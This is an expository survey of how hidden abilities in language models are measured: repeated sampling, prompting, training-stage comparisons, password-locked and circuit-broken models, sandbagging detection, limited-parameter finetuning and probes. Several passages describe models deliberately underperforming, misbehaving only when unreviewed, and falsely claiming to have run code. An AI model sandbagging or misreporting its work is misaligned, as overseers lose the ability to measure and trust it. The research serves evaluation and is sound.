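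These are good reasons to test the released model, but its scores still don't measure ability. An ability hidden by refusals could become available if users find prompts that get round them, thieves copy the weights, or the developer relaxes the safeguards. In September 2026, Anthropic released one model as both Claude Fable 5.1, for general use, and Claude Mythos 5.1, which has different safeguards. Testing Fable 5.1 on a restricted subject in biology or cybersecurity would give little evidence of what Mythos 5.1 can do there. The European code also requires tests of the safeguards, including under attack.

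| What is tested | Question it answers | What else a low score could mean |
|---|---|---|
| Released model, ordinary prompts | What will most users get? | The model refused, or the prompts were poor |
| Released model, under attack | How much can a determined user get past the safeguards? | The attackers lacked skill or time |
| Helpful-only model, strong elicitation | What could the model do if the safeguards failed? | Something other than refusal held it back |
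| Base model | What could the model do before post-training? | The base model was hard to question |

A developer deciding whether to release a model needs at least the first three. Publishing the results separately, as Anthropic did for Opus 4.8's cybersecurity tests, also lets outsiders distinguish a model with stronger safeguards from a less capable one.

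## Detection by sampling, prompting and comparing training stages

Outsiders rarely have access to a helpful-only model, and removing refusals doesn't bring out an answer that style training has made rare. But they can ask the same question many times or in different ways, and with open models they can also ask versions from earlier stages of training. None of these methods changes the weights, so new training can't have created any capability they reveal.

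### Repeated sampling

The simplest method is to give the model the same prompt *k* times and check every answer. By the formula given earlier, 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, a tester who wants a 95% chance of seeing an answer of probability *p* needs

k ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p).

In the earlier two-answer example, preference training cut the less familiar answer's probability from 1/3 to about 0.95%. Finding that answer takes 8 tries before training and about 313 after.

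A success shows that the model can produce the answer, provided that guessing would not have produced it as often. Repeated failure only sets an upper limit on *p*, the probability that the model produces the answer on a single try. After *k* failures in a row, the tester can be 95% confident that *p* is below about 3/*k*, so after 300 failures the model might still produce the answer almost once in 100 tries. Qu (2026) points out in *Primitives and Paths* that no finite number of samples can distinguish a probability of zero from a very small one.

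Common sampling settings make rare answers harder to find. A *temperature* of 0.6 raises every token's probability to the power 1/0.6 before rescaling. In the two-answer example, this changes the odds against the unfamiliar answer from 104 to 1 to about 2,300 to 1, and the tester then needs about 6,900 tries. A *top-p* setting of 0.95 keeps only the most probable tokens that together reach 95%. The familiar answer passes 95% by itself, so the unfamiliar answer could never appear. Several of the studies below use these same settings, so their results describe what a model produces under them.

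The method also needs a reliable checker. If a model's answer is correct in 1% of tries and the checker wrongly accepts 1% of incorrect answers, about half the answers it accepts are wrong. If the model had no ability at all, the checker would still accept at least one of 313 answers about 96% of the time.

Researchers usually report *pass@k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* tries. To reduce noise, they draw a larger number of samples, *n*, count the correct ones, *c*, and calculate the chance that *k* samples picked from the *n* would include a correct one:

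pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. With 2 correct answers in 100 samples, pass@10 is 19%.

Models with the same pass@1 can have very different pass@k at larger *k*. A model that always solves half the problems and never solves the rest has a pass@k of 50% for every *k*, while a model with a 50% chance of solving any problem on each attempt has a pass@10 of 99.9%.

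### Whether reinforcement learning adds ability

Differences of this kind started a debate about reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after such training. In mathematics, the trained models did better on a single try, but the base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of tries. On Minerva, a set that includes many physics problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about 9 points at 128 tries. In another experiment, training raised the single-try score on the training problems from 26.1% to 42.5% but lowered the share solved within 256 tries. Yue and colleagues conclude that the training makes existing solutions more likely without adding new ones. Distillation, in which a model imitates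 worked solutions from a stronger one, raised the score at every number of tries.

Lucky guesses could explain part of this result. Answers in the AIME competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses have a 64% chance of including the right one. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems that the base model solved. They found at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 problems in GSM8K, and for 5 of 6 in AIME 2024 after leaving out an ambiguous case. The results in programming were similar, and a program is unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck. However, the programming comparisons started from models that already had some post-training.

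Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, think guessing matters much more. They counted a success only if the answer was correct and the reasoning was correct and complete. They used an 8-billion-parameter model to grade each piece of reasoning several times, and checked some of its grades on the hardest problems by hand. By this measure, the trained 32-billion-parameter model outperformed its base model on AIME 2024 and 2025 at every *k* up to 1,024. The 2025 problems are better evidence because they appeared after the base model's training data ended. The advantage was less clear on two easier sets, and there was none on Minerva.

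Although the plain count probably overstates what base models can do, the stricter count may understate it. A judge that requires complete reasoning also rejects correct solutions that skip steps, and a base model that hasn't been trained to explain itself may write more of them. Reading the reasoning also doesn't catch every lucky guess because, as Yu and colleagues note, a model can write steps that are easy to check but have no causal link to its answer.

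Other replies concern skills that a model has separately but cannot combine. Qu describes an experiment in which Yuan and colleagues taught a model two functions, *f* and *g*, but withheld the combination f(g(x)). Reinforcement learning then taught the model to combine them, and the skill carried over to new settings. *Select and Improve* (2026) reports a less encouraging result with chains of small algebra problems, where each uses the previous answer. Reinforcement learning extended the skill to chains of three to five parts, but only if supervised training had included some two-part chains. Without them, it brought no improvement, even though the model could do each part.

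The likely reason is that training can only reward successes that occur. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, cites a formal argument that this family of methods makes no progress if the base model never produces a correct answer. Qu's experiments on three small models fit this argument. Models that could reliably carry out every step sometimes failed to improve because they never produced a complete solution during training, and a modest amount of supervised practice in combining steps was enough to start improvement. Qu therefore argues that the debate has no general answer, because the outcome depends on whether the starting model ever produces whole solutions and whether it has the separate skills.

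Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, studied a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters whose single-try score on 120 AIME problems rose from 10.0% to 19.3% after reinforcement learning. To find where in a solution the gain arises, they had the base model write the solutions again but substituted the trained model's token wherever the two models' most probable next tokens differed. The substitutions made up about 4% of the tokens and recovered about 90% of the gain. The researchers also tried sharpening the base model's own distribution, making its more probable solutions even more probable. This recovered none of the gain on these problems, so the training had done more than sharpen that distribution.

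With 256 tries, the mixture solved 67.5% of the problems, compared with 61.4% for the trained model alone. That fits Yue and colleagues' finding that training narrows the set of problems a model can solve.

On this evidence, reinforcement learning of this kind mostly makes a model more reliable at finding solutions it could already reach, and it can build new combinations once some attempts succeed. The most useful cases for finding hidden abilities are problems that the base model sometimes solves and the trained model never does. Yue and colleagues found that such training increased the number of problems with no correct samples. The trained model may still be able to solve some of these problems, but too rarely for a correct solution to appear in the samples.

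### Asking for several answers at once

Repeated sampling takes a lot of compute when the answer is rare. *PRISM* (2026) notes that repeated samples from post-trained models keep revisiting the same lines of thought, which makes rare but stronger outputs harder to discover. In their paper on typicality bias, Zhang and colleagues propose an alternative called *Verbalized Sampling*, in which the prompt asks for several answers in one reply, each with its probability. For example, the prompt might request five jokes about coffee, optionally specifying that each should have a probability below 0.10.

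The reasoning is that a tuned model gives the most typical response to whatever the prompt requests. A request for one joke about coffee tends to produce the same joke, but a typical set of five jokes with probabilities contains different ones. The table compares the request with probabilities to an ordinary request and to a request for a list without probabilities, averaged over the models tested. The first three rows are scores for how much the responses vary in meaning. The last row is the share of known correct answers that appeared in 100 responses to questions such as "Name a US state".

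| Task | One answer per request | Plain list | List with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 |
| Stories | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 |
| Jokes | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 |
| Questions with many answers | 10% | 64% | 67% |

The plain list alone produced about 60% to 95% of the improvement, depending on the task. With both kinds of list, the share of correct responses fell from 100% to 96% on the questions with many answers, and writing quality fell somewhat, though less in larger models. A variant that asks the model to think step by step before answering avoided the loss of quality in the larger models. These models also gained more variety from the method than the smaller ones.

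*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found no consistent benefit from asking models to give probabilities with their answers. When the user's message asked for up to 100 answers, GPT-4o covered 92.8% of the possible answers without probabilities and 87.2% with them. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters covered 92.4% without probabilities and 93.8% with them. When the request was in the system prompt, adding probabilities helped both models, but the results were lower than the best results from the user's message. A tester who wants variety could therefore start by asking for a list without probabilities.

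The probabilities a model writes for its possible answers may not match how often it would give each one. When asked directly for a US state, a model answered California 95% of the time. The probabilities that Claude 4 Sonnet wrote for all 50 states, averaged over ten trials, were close to how often each state's name appears in a large collection of training text. The written probabilities reflected knowledge that the model's ordinary answers did not show, but they predicted those answers poorly.

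If a model is asked to list five answers and one is correct, the model can produce the correct answer. But a list of five has five chances to be right, so it should be compared with five ordinary tries rather than one. The formula for independent tries does not apply, because the answers in a list depend on one another. If the correct answer is missing, a longer list might have included it. Most of the measured gains from asking for lists come from tasks with many good answers, and they are weak evidence about a hard problem whose only correct solution looks strange.

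### Worked examples, roles and formats

Putting a few solved problems before the question often helps a model that has an ability but doesn't recognise what kind of answer the tester wants. The model continues the pattern that the examples set. But examples can also teach a method or hint at the answer. To separate these effects, testers can repeat the test with examples that have the same layout but come from an unrelated subject. If these help just as much, the original examples helped only by showing the format.

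A tester can also change the model's role. Instead of asking an assistant for its opinion, the tester can have the model continue a document in which a specialist answers the question, or tell it to put accuracy ahead of kindness. If the model then does better on fresh questions, and the new prompt contains no extra information about the answers, the earlier role was suppressing them. A lack of improvement is much less informative, because the same prompt can affect models differently. For example, the document about introspection raised one model's detection of injected concepts but lowered another's.

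Very small changes in format can affect a model's score. The trained model in *What RL Brings to Reasoning* almost always began its solutions with "Alright", while the base model varied its openings. Forcing the base model to start with "Alright" and then letting it write the rest raised its single-try score from 10.0% to 13.2%, about 35% of the gain from reinforcement learning. The word contains no mathematics, so the base model already had this part of the ability, but an ordinary prompt didn't bring it out. The later substitutions added another 5.2 points. Fixed rules for inserting words such as "Wait", which the trained model uses often, did not reproduce that second gain.

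Testers who try many prompts and report the best score can overestimate a model's ability. Suppose a model guesses on 100 questions with four options each. Its expected score is 25%, but the best of 20 prompts will score about 33% by luck. Testers can avoid this error by choosing the prompt on one set of questions and measuring the result on another.

### Comparing the stages of training

If the developer has published the base model and the later versions, a tester can ask all of them the same questions. A fall in the score from one version to the next shows at which stage the correct answers disappeared. To find out whether that stage hid the ability or damaged it, the tester needs to apply the methods above to the later version.

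OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 contains an early comparison of a model's *calibration*, the match between its confidence and its accuracy, before and after post-training. When a well-calibrated model gives options a probability of 70%, about 70% of them are correct. Post-training increased the average gap between GPT-4's confidence and accuracy from 0.7 to 7.4 percentage points on part of the multiple-choice test MMLU. It barely changed the model's score on the multiple-choice sections of a range of exams, which was 73.7% before and 74.0% after.

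A training method that sharpens probabilities could have this effect. For example, a base model might give its choice a probability of 70% on two-option questions and be right 70% of the time. If training cubes the odds, the same choice gets 93%, but the model is still right only 70% of the time. A tester can still use an assistant's probabilities to rank the options, but their exact values are less informative.

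Newer assistants can also be underconfident in their answers. Claude Fable 5.2 was underconfident in the authorship study, although that study used written statements of confidence instead of token probabilities.

Among newer open models, post-training often raises the score itself. With one try per problem, the Qwen3 model in *What RL Brings to Reasoning* went from 71.1% to 84.4% after post-training on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. With 16 tries, the base model still trailed the post-trained one, 82.9% to 94.7%. But on the easier problems of GSM8K, Karouzos and colleagues found almost no difference between the training stages after 16 tries. Whether a base model catches up therefore depends on the problems and on how many tries it gets.

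### Why base models fail

A base model may score low on a test because of how it writes its responses rather than what it knows about the subject. Yue and colleagues report that, without worked examples, base models often wrote badly formatted or nonsensical responses, even to problems they solved in other samples. The Qwen3 base model sometimes continued the chat format before answering, and about 12% of its responses to the AIME problems contained no final answer. A program that looks for a final answer marks these responses wrong.

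Post-training therefore reveals much of what evaluators can measure. Anyone who tested the base model with only a plain question would greatly underestimate what it knows, and the assistant's higher score would look like new learning. A tester who takes an assistant's refusal as a lack of ability makes the same mistake in the opposite direction. The experiments on injected concepts also showed that the earlier version isn't always the more capable one.

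### Making the comparison fairer

Yue and colleagues gave the base and trained models the same prompt, leaving out worked examples in case they improved the base model's reasoning. The prompt was usually the one used in reinforcement learning, so this seemingly fair comparison favored the trained model. That strengthens their finding that base models caught up, since they did so with an unfamiliar prompt, but it would weaken a finding that a base model lacked an ability.

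A more informative design tests both the base model and the assistant with a plain question and with a page of worked examples. If the base model does well only with the examples and the assistant does well with either prompt, post-training has mainly made the ability easier to reach. If the assistant does worse than the base model with both prompts, post-training has hidden or removed some of the ability. Researchers should again use a separate set of questions to choose each version's best prompt.

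Scoring by probability does not require the model to follow instructions. The tester supplies the possible answers and measures the probability the model assigns to each. When answers differ in length, testers usually compare the average log probability per token. If the correct answer scores highest on many questions, the model can distinguish right answers from wrong ones, even if it would never have written the right ones itself. However, choosing among supplied answers is easier than producing one unaided. The method also requires access to the probabilities, which developers of closed models rarely offer for the base version.

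Yue and colleagues used a related measure, *perplexity*, for whole solutions. It is the exponential of the negative score, so a low value means the text is predictable to the model. They found that the trained model's solutions were about as predictable to the base model as the most predictable solutions the base model wrote itself. From this they infer that the base model could readily have written the trained model's solutions. However, they compared solutions to only two problems, with 16 solutions from each model.

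An average over a long text can also hide the one step that matters. If the base model gives one token in a 1,000-token solution a probability of 1 in 10,000, that token raises the perplexity of the whole solution by only about 0.9%, yet the base model would almost never produce it. This is a serious weakness, since a few per cent of the tokens accounted for most of the gain in the Qwen3 experiment. Listing the least probable tokens beside the average would show which steps the base model was unlikely to take.

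## Detection by further training and by reading internal activity

When no prompt brings out an answer, researchers who have a model's weights can train it a little further to see whether the ability returns, or look for the answer in its internal activity. Redwood Research names training on the task and prompting a helpful-only model as the two common ways to elicit a capability. But training may teach the skill it seems to reveal, and a model may be unable to use information that researchers can read in its internal activity.

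### How much a few examples can teach

A small set of examples contains little information. The answer to a four-option question contains at most 2 bits, since two yes-or-no choices can pick out one of four options. The answers to 512 such questions contain at most 1,024 bits, or 128 bytes, about as much as one sentence of plain text. Suppose a model can only guess on questions about law, medicine and history, and training on those 512 answers raises its score on new questions to 60%. The facts needed for that score would not fit into 128 bytes, so the model must have had most of them already.

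This argument is weaker when the examples are long, because a model can learn a method from a worked solution. It is also weaker for some skills that require very little new information if the model already has the parts. A model that can add, for instance, could probably learn from a few examples to write its sums backwards. The number of examples is therefore useful but inconclusive evidence of whether training revealed an ability or taught it.

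### Password-locked models

To test how well further training reveals hidden abilities, researchers need models whose hidden abilities they already know. Few such models occur naturally, so Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) made their own in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*. They trained each model to give strong answers when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. For example, a DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters wrote code as badly as one with 1 billion unless it received the password.

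The score with the password shows how much ability the model is hiding. The researchers then tried to reach that score without the password by training the model further on some problems and testing it on others. They did this for programming, competition mathematics, the multiple-choice test MMLU, and "critiques", in which the model explains the mistake in a piece of code.

Training on good examples worked with little data. On tasks with long answers, training repeatedly on a single example often recovered most of the hidden performance, and 512 examples did little better than four. MMLU required a few hundred examples. Greenblatt and colleagues think this is because its answers are single choices, which contain less information than a full solution and are easier to memorise.

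The method fell short on critiques. The trained model never reached its score with the password, probably because it could not imitate the reference critiques well. The gap almost disappeared when the training examples came from the model that the locked model had learned to imitate when given the password. This matters for unfamiliar abilities because testers usually have only familiar-looking examples to train on, and a model might do the task best in some other way.

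The other problem was poor examples. Models trained on answers from Llama 7B, a weaker model, did better than Llama 7B itself but often far worse than they could with the password, and adding more of these examples didn't help. Greenblatt and colleagues argue that this weakens the conclusions of Anthropic's 2024 evaluation of Claude 3, which used examples from an earlier Claude model. If a model is more capable than any person or model available to write examples for it, evaluations that rely on this kind of training may underestimate its abilities.

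### When testers can only recognise success

Testers who can't write a good answer but can check one can use reinforcement learning. In one version of the experiment, the locked model made 640 attempts in each round, and the researchers trained it on the best 64. After repeated rounds, it recovered most of its hidden ability in programming and critiques. Repeated rounds of DPO gave similar results.

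Reinforcement learning did much worse in mathematics because the model that the locked one imitated solved too few problems. When the locked model imitated a source of random tokens, there was nothing useful to reward. If a correct solution appears once in 10,000 attempts, a round of 640 attempts has only about a 6% chance of containing one. Even if a round does contain one, the other 63 solutions chosen for training will be wrong.

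Combining the two methods often helped. Training on a few mediocre examples gave the model some successes to build on, and reinforcement learning then reached high accuracy in fewer steps than it did alone. But testers may not have even mediocre examples of an ability that nobody expects.

### Comparing the methods

Hofstätter and colleagues designed two kinds of locked model to evaluate elicitation techniques in *The Elicitation Game* (2025). One kind is locked with a password, as described above, and the other, called "circuit-broken", is trained differently. Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues used both kinds to compare several methods in *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks* (2026). The table shows the percentage of correct answers for locked models built on two Mistral models, a base model and an instruction-tuned assistant.

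| Method | Password-locked, base | Password-locked, assistant | Circuit-broken, base | Circuit-broken, assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the start of the answer for the model | 57.0 | 50.3 | 60.8 | 25.4 |
| Five worked examples in the prompt | 57.8 | 51.4 | 26.8 | 28.1 |
| Random noise added to the weights | 15.6 | 15.5 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Fine-tuning all the weights | 28.2 | 17.8 | 58.4 | 29.4 |
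| Fine-tuning a small add-on (LoRA) | 39.2 | 21.5 | 55.2 | 34.0 |
| Training selected attention heads | 52.3 | 51.6 | 57.1 | 39.2 |

No method was best for every model. Prompting worked better than ordinary fine-tuning on the password-locked models, which seems to contradict the earlier results. The number of examples may explain part of the discrepancy. In related experiments, Niyigaba and colleagues used as few as 4 or 16 examples, whereas Greenblatt and colleagues needed a few hundred for multiple-choice questions. The fine-tuning results also varied widely from run to run.

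The last row comes from a new method that groups *attention heads*, the parts of a model that move information from one token to another. The researchers ran each of four models on 400 MMLU questions, once with a prompt to answer correctly and once with a prompt that rewarded wrong answers. They then grouped the heads that tended to vary together across the questions. The heads in a group were less strongly connected when the model was underperforming on purpose, in all four models and with all four grouping methods.

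They next switched off the heads that had lost the most connections within their groups. This recovered more accuracy than switching off the same number of randomly chosen heads, and reduced accuracy under the honest prompt by at most 1.25 points. When told to underperform, Llama 3.3 70B scored 20% on MMLU with five worked examples, and 47% with the same examples and the selected heads off. On the locked models, however, switching the heads off raised accuracy by less than 1.4 points under either kind of prompt. The larger gains in the table's last row required using correct examples to train small adjustments to the heads.

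The method needs two conditions to compare, one in which the model tries to answer correctly and one in which it doesn't. Ordinary tuning sometimes provides both. For example, a model tuned to be warm may answer a plain question correctly but fail when the user is sad and mistaken. If an answer is missing under every prompt, it is less clear what researchers should compare.

### Teaching or revealing

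The main objection to such training is that it may teach the skill it is meant to reveal. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, point out that a model with a hidden ability and a model without the ability can score the same before training, and that more training data can raise both scores.

The clearest way to show that a model already had an ability is to change the model in a way that contains no information about the task, such as adding random noise. When Qwen3-32B was told to underperform on MMLU, noise raised its accuracy from about 27% to 56%, so it must already have been able to answer many of those questions. However, a model that deliberately avoids correct answers can score below the guessing rate of 25%, and noise may bring it back to 25% just by disrupting the avoidance. Only a score clearly above that rate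 is evidence of ability. If noise doesn't raise the score, that isn't evidence that the model lacks the ability, since noise didn't help with the locked models.

Greenblatt and colleagues found a similar effect when they trained locked models on answers from the weak model those models already imitated. Accuracy rose slightly on two of the four tasks, even though the examples were no better than the locked models' own visible answers. The bias vector that made Gemma report injected concepts could also have added little new knowledge, because it is a single fixed list of numbers.

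If training on one subject brings back an ability on *held-out tasks* from another, the examples probably didn't teach that ability. In a model password-locked on both programming and mathematics, 512 examples from one subject could unlock the other, often even when each had its own password. Transfer between MMLU subjects was less consistent. Training on a subject outside the locked set also worked poorly, so a failure to transfer doesn't show that the ability is absent.

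Researchers can also use the same examples to train a *control model* that never had the ability. If it improves as quickly as the model under test, the tested model is probably learning the ability from the examples. The password experiments include a rough control of this kind, because the weak models had trained on the strong models' answers and remained weak. But most of them were also much smaller, which might have slowed their learning. A better control would match the tested model in size and general training, which is hard to arrange for a commercial assistant.

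### Counting the bits a model learns

Donoway and colleagues propose measuring how much a model learns during training. Before the model trains on each example, they record its *loss*, the negative logarithm of the probability it gives the correct answer. Using base 2 gives the loss in bits. A model that gives the correct answer a probability of 50% has a loss of 1 bit, and one that gives it 93% has a loss of about 0.1 bits. The *excess description length* (EDL) of *n* examples is

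EDL = (sum of the losses on the examples, each measured before training on it) − n · (final average loss on fresh examples).

The first part is the model's total prediction loss on the training answers, measured as it learned. The second is the total loss the finished model would have on the same number of new answers. The difference measures how much the model learned from the training examples that also helps on new ones.

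Suppose two models start by guessing on two-option questions and train on 1,000 of them. Both begin with a loss of 1 bit per question and end at 0.1 bits. The first model reaches that level after five questions, so its total loss is 5 + 995 × 0.1, or 104.5 bits, and its EDL is 4.5 bits. The second improves steadily throughout, so its total loss is about 550 bits and its EDL is about 450. Their scores before and after training are the same, but the second model had to learn about 100 times as much, so the first probably had the ability already.

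This measure also distinguishes learning from memorising. If the training answers are random coin flips, each takes about 1 bit to encode before the model has seen it, and each new answer still takes about 1 bit after training. The EDL is therefore close to zero even if the model has memorised every training answer.

Learning the answer format can raise a model's score, and the gain can be mistaken for a hidden ability. Suppose a model rarely replies with A, B, C or D on a multiple-choice test and scores almost zero. After training on a few examples, it always replies with one of the letters and scores 25%, the score expected from guessing. As with worked examples in a prompt, training on questions from an unrelated subject can separate the effect of learning the format from the ability itself.

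EDL also depends on the training settings, since a model that learns slowly will have high losses for longer. It should therefore be compared between models trained in the same way. An ability that matters for only a few examples contributes little to the total, so an average over ordinary questions could miss it.

*Bits That Count* applies EDL to real models, on tasks including arithmetic, reading comprehension and multi-step reasoning. It reports that revealing an ability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching one to a comparable level, in many cases only a few bits from a single example. Its controlled experiments link this difference to whether the model already had relevant knowledge. These results support using EDL to tell hidden abilities from missing ones, although a borderline result would still be hard to classify.

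### Training very few parameters

Researchers can also leave most of a model's weights fixed to limit how much it can learn. In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025), Donoway and colleagues trained only a small number of randomly chosen parameters and compared the result with training all of them. Training 10 to 100 parameters recovered up to half of the improvement from full training, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%.

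*How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) measured a capacity of about 3.95 bits per parameter when training a whole model to memorise. If a few parameters trained alone can store about as much each, 100 of them could store about 400 bits, or 50 bytes, which is too little for most of the knowledge a difficult test requires. Ten thousand could store about 5 kilobytes, roughly two pages of text, so training more parameters makes it harder to rule out that the training taught the model what it needed for the test.

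Many researchers use *LoRA* (low-rank adaptation), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a much smaller set of added ones. According to *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory* (2026), the added weights can store only a limited amount of new knowledge, and this limit rises with their number. Using a small LoRA therefore reduces the risk that the training itself teaches the model the capability being tested for.

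The type of training also matters. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* tested whether models could store two-digit secrets. Models trained with supervised fine-tuning stored 92% of the information, while those trained with a common form of reinforcement learning stored none. An improvement after a short run of reinforcement learning is therefore less likely to come from memorised answers, but it could still come from a new combination of skills, as in the experiments in the previous section.

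### Searching for hidden tendencies

Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, used a similar limit to look for tendencies instead of abilities. Any of their models could produce the behaviour in question, but some did so only in particular situations. The researchers trained a random fraction *p* of the available parameters on blatant examples of the behaviour, then calculated

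recovery = (behaviour score after training the fraction p) / (behaviour score after training all of them).

If a model already has the tendency, a small fraction should be enough to bring it out. A model without it should need more.

The first experiment used five small models built to misbehave only when the prompt said that nobody would review their replies. One left out obvious safety warnings, and another agreed with bad reasoning. Each had a control that always behaved well. Ten ways of provoking the bad behaviour, such as writing the start of a reply or giving the model a different character, failed to distinguish the models from their controls. Training 5% of the parameters distinguished them in all five pairs, although the model that left tasks unfinished differed most from its control when 10% to 50% were trained. If the fraction was too small, neither version learned anything, and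 if it was too large, both learned the behaviour.

The method also worked on a tendency that nobody had deliberately built in. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model, sometimes claims to have run code when it had no way to do so. The researchers' ordinary test prompts never produced this behaviour, but an earlier large-scale search had found prompts that did. With 5% of the parameters trained, recovery was 0.64 for these false claims and 0.00 for insulting the user and for recommending hard drugs, two behaviours the search had not found.

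Comparisons between different behaviours are harder to interpret than comparisons between matched models. Safety training probably suppresses recommending drugs more than it suppresses exaggerating work. A model may therefore be slower to learn to recommend drugs because of that training, rather than because it lacks the tendency. The researchers did not establish how often the method gives false alarms or misses something.

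Testers can use the method without knowing what situation triggers a behaviour, which makes it promising for abilities that appear only under unusual prompts. They still need some idea of what to look for, because the method requires examples of the behaviour. The examples need not match exactly, and ones on related topics were enough to distinguish seven models built by another group from the ordinary version.

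### Reading an answer from internal activity

A *probe* is a small classifier that reads a model's activations. In its simplest form, it multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability, such as the probability that an answer is correct. Researchers train the probe on answers they have already marked, without changing the model.

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, used probes to test whether three assistants with 7 to 9 billion parameters had more factual knowledge than their outputs showed. They asked about 1,700 questions with a single correct answer, such as who wrote a book or which company made a product. For each question, they collected 1,000 answers from the model and added the correct one if it was missing. They then compared every correct answer with every wrong one and calculated

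K = pairs with the correct answer ranked higher / all pairs.

One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. B58 is also the name of a BMW engine, and Gemma gave BMW a probability of 76% and Volvo about 1%. Pairing each of two correct wordings with each of four wrong answers made eight pairs. Ranking the answers by probability got three pairs right. Asking the model whether each answer was true, and ranking by the probability of "True", got five right, and the probe got all eight.

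Across the three models, K was on average 40% higher with the probe than with the best method based on outputs. The difference was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. Asking the model to verify an answer always worked better than using the probability that it would write the answer, so asking a different question gave access to some of the knowledge.

For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked a correct answer above every wrong one even though that answer never appeared in the 1,000 attempts. This is unlikely to be luck when there are many wrong candidates. With 100 wrong candidates, a random ranking would put the correct answer first only about 1% of the time.

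The probe may still have used clues other than knowledge of the particular fact. It was trained on other questions of the same four kinds, so it could have learned what a typical correct author or company name looks like. Easy examples can make a probe look better than it is, so *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025) tests probes for factual accuracy on more plausible statements, including some taken from models' own answers. Gekhman and colleagues reduced the problem by comparing answers to the same question.

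They tested only finished assistants, so their results don't show that post-training caused the gap. The multilingual study showed that base models can also have knowledge that is hard to get by asking.

### From a readable fact to a usable ability

The same experiment shows that a model can contain information it is unable to use. The models' ordinary answers were right 21.2% of the time. Choosing the answer that the probe scored highest from 1,000 attempts raised this to 23.7%. When the researchers also added the correct answer wherever it was missing, the probe's choices were right 32.0% of the time. Of this 10.8-point gain, 8.3 points depended on the researchers supplying the answer, so the models could not produce most of the extra knowledge that the probe could read on their own.

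As with forced choices between authors, picking the right company from a list doesn't show that the model can name it unaided. To show that, researchers would need a prompt or a little training that gets the model to write the correct answer to new questions, or evidence that its written answer depends on the information the probe detected.

The distinction is larger for tasks that take several steps. A probe might detect that a proof contains a mistake, but writing a correct proof also requires finding a method and carrying it out. Gekhman and colleagues studied only short factual answers, so their figures are little help in estimating how much skill of that kind models have but don't show.

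### Finding the wrong feature

Training a probe normally requires correct answers, which people may not have for difficult or unfamiliar questions. *Unsupervised* methods try to work without them. One such method, contrast-consistent search, gives the model a claim followed by "yes" and the same claim followed by "no". It then looks for a pattern in the activations that takes clearly opposite values in the two cases. A pattern that tracks truth should do this, because if a claim is true, its denial is false.

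But other features also behave this way. If the prompt says that a character named Alice agrees with the claim, then "yes" matches Alice's opinion and "no" contradicts it. A method that searches only for consistent opposites can't distinguish Alice's opinion from the truth.

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested how often this happens. They used probes, prompts built from the model's own earlier labels, and methods trained on easy questions but meant to work on harder ones. The main task was to choose between a correct and an incorrect solution to a school mathematics problem. When the prompt said that a character agreed with one of the two solutions, chosen at random, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Adding extra punctuation to a solution usually lowered accuracy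 by less than 5 points, and changing its tense by less than 2. The researchers suggest that the character's agreement was more prominent inside the model than the punctuation or tense.

The problem was more serious with statements from the fact-checking website PolitiFact, which came from an existing dataset that labels accuracy and political leaning separately. When the prompt asked whether a statement was factually correct, nearly every method still sorted the statements mainly by their politics. A researcher without the correct labels might have thought the methods had separated true claims from false ones.

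Most methods also had trouble distinguishing safe computer commands from malicious ones when nearly all the training examples were safe. On a mixture of mathematics and political opinions, their confidence was about as high for the opinions, which have no agreed answer, as for the mathematics. Combining several methods sometimes helped, but not reliably.

These failures matter especially for unfamiliar answers. A base model learns from human writing, so common beliefs could be more prominent inside it than the truth. Canavan and colleagues list human beliefs among the features that might cause this problem, but they tested other features. If common beliefs are more prominent, an unsupervised probe would work well on familiar facts and fail where the correct answer surprises people. Researchers can check for this with questions whose correct answers they know but most people get wrong.

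### From locked models to ordinary assistants

Researchers built password-locked models to hide selected skills, so they know which skill is missing and can measure how much there is to recover by testing the model with the password. With an ordinary assistant, they don't know which skills are hidden and have no password to test with. The base model's score is only a rough guide, since later training may have improved some abilities while hiding others.

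Greenblatt and colleagues also warn that their locks may be unusually simple. A model can learn a rule such as "do well if the password is present", whereas ordinary training may hide an ability in a way that depends on many features of the conversation. The experiments also trained the models to do the hidden task well, which may have made that ability easier to recover than one they had not been trained on.

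Experiments with very small models that learned to apply simple functions to lists of digits tested part of this concern. Models that had the lock from the start of training needed two to four times as many examples to unlock as models locked afterwards. Among those locked afterwards, more training on the lock made unlocking harder. Commercial post-training is far more extensive than the training in these experiments, so one example may not be enough to undo its effects.

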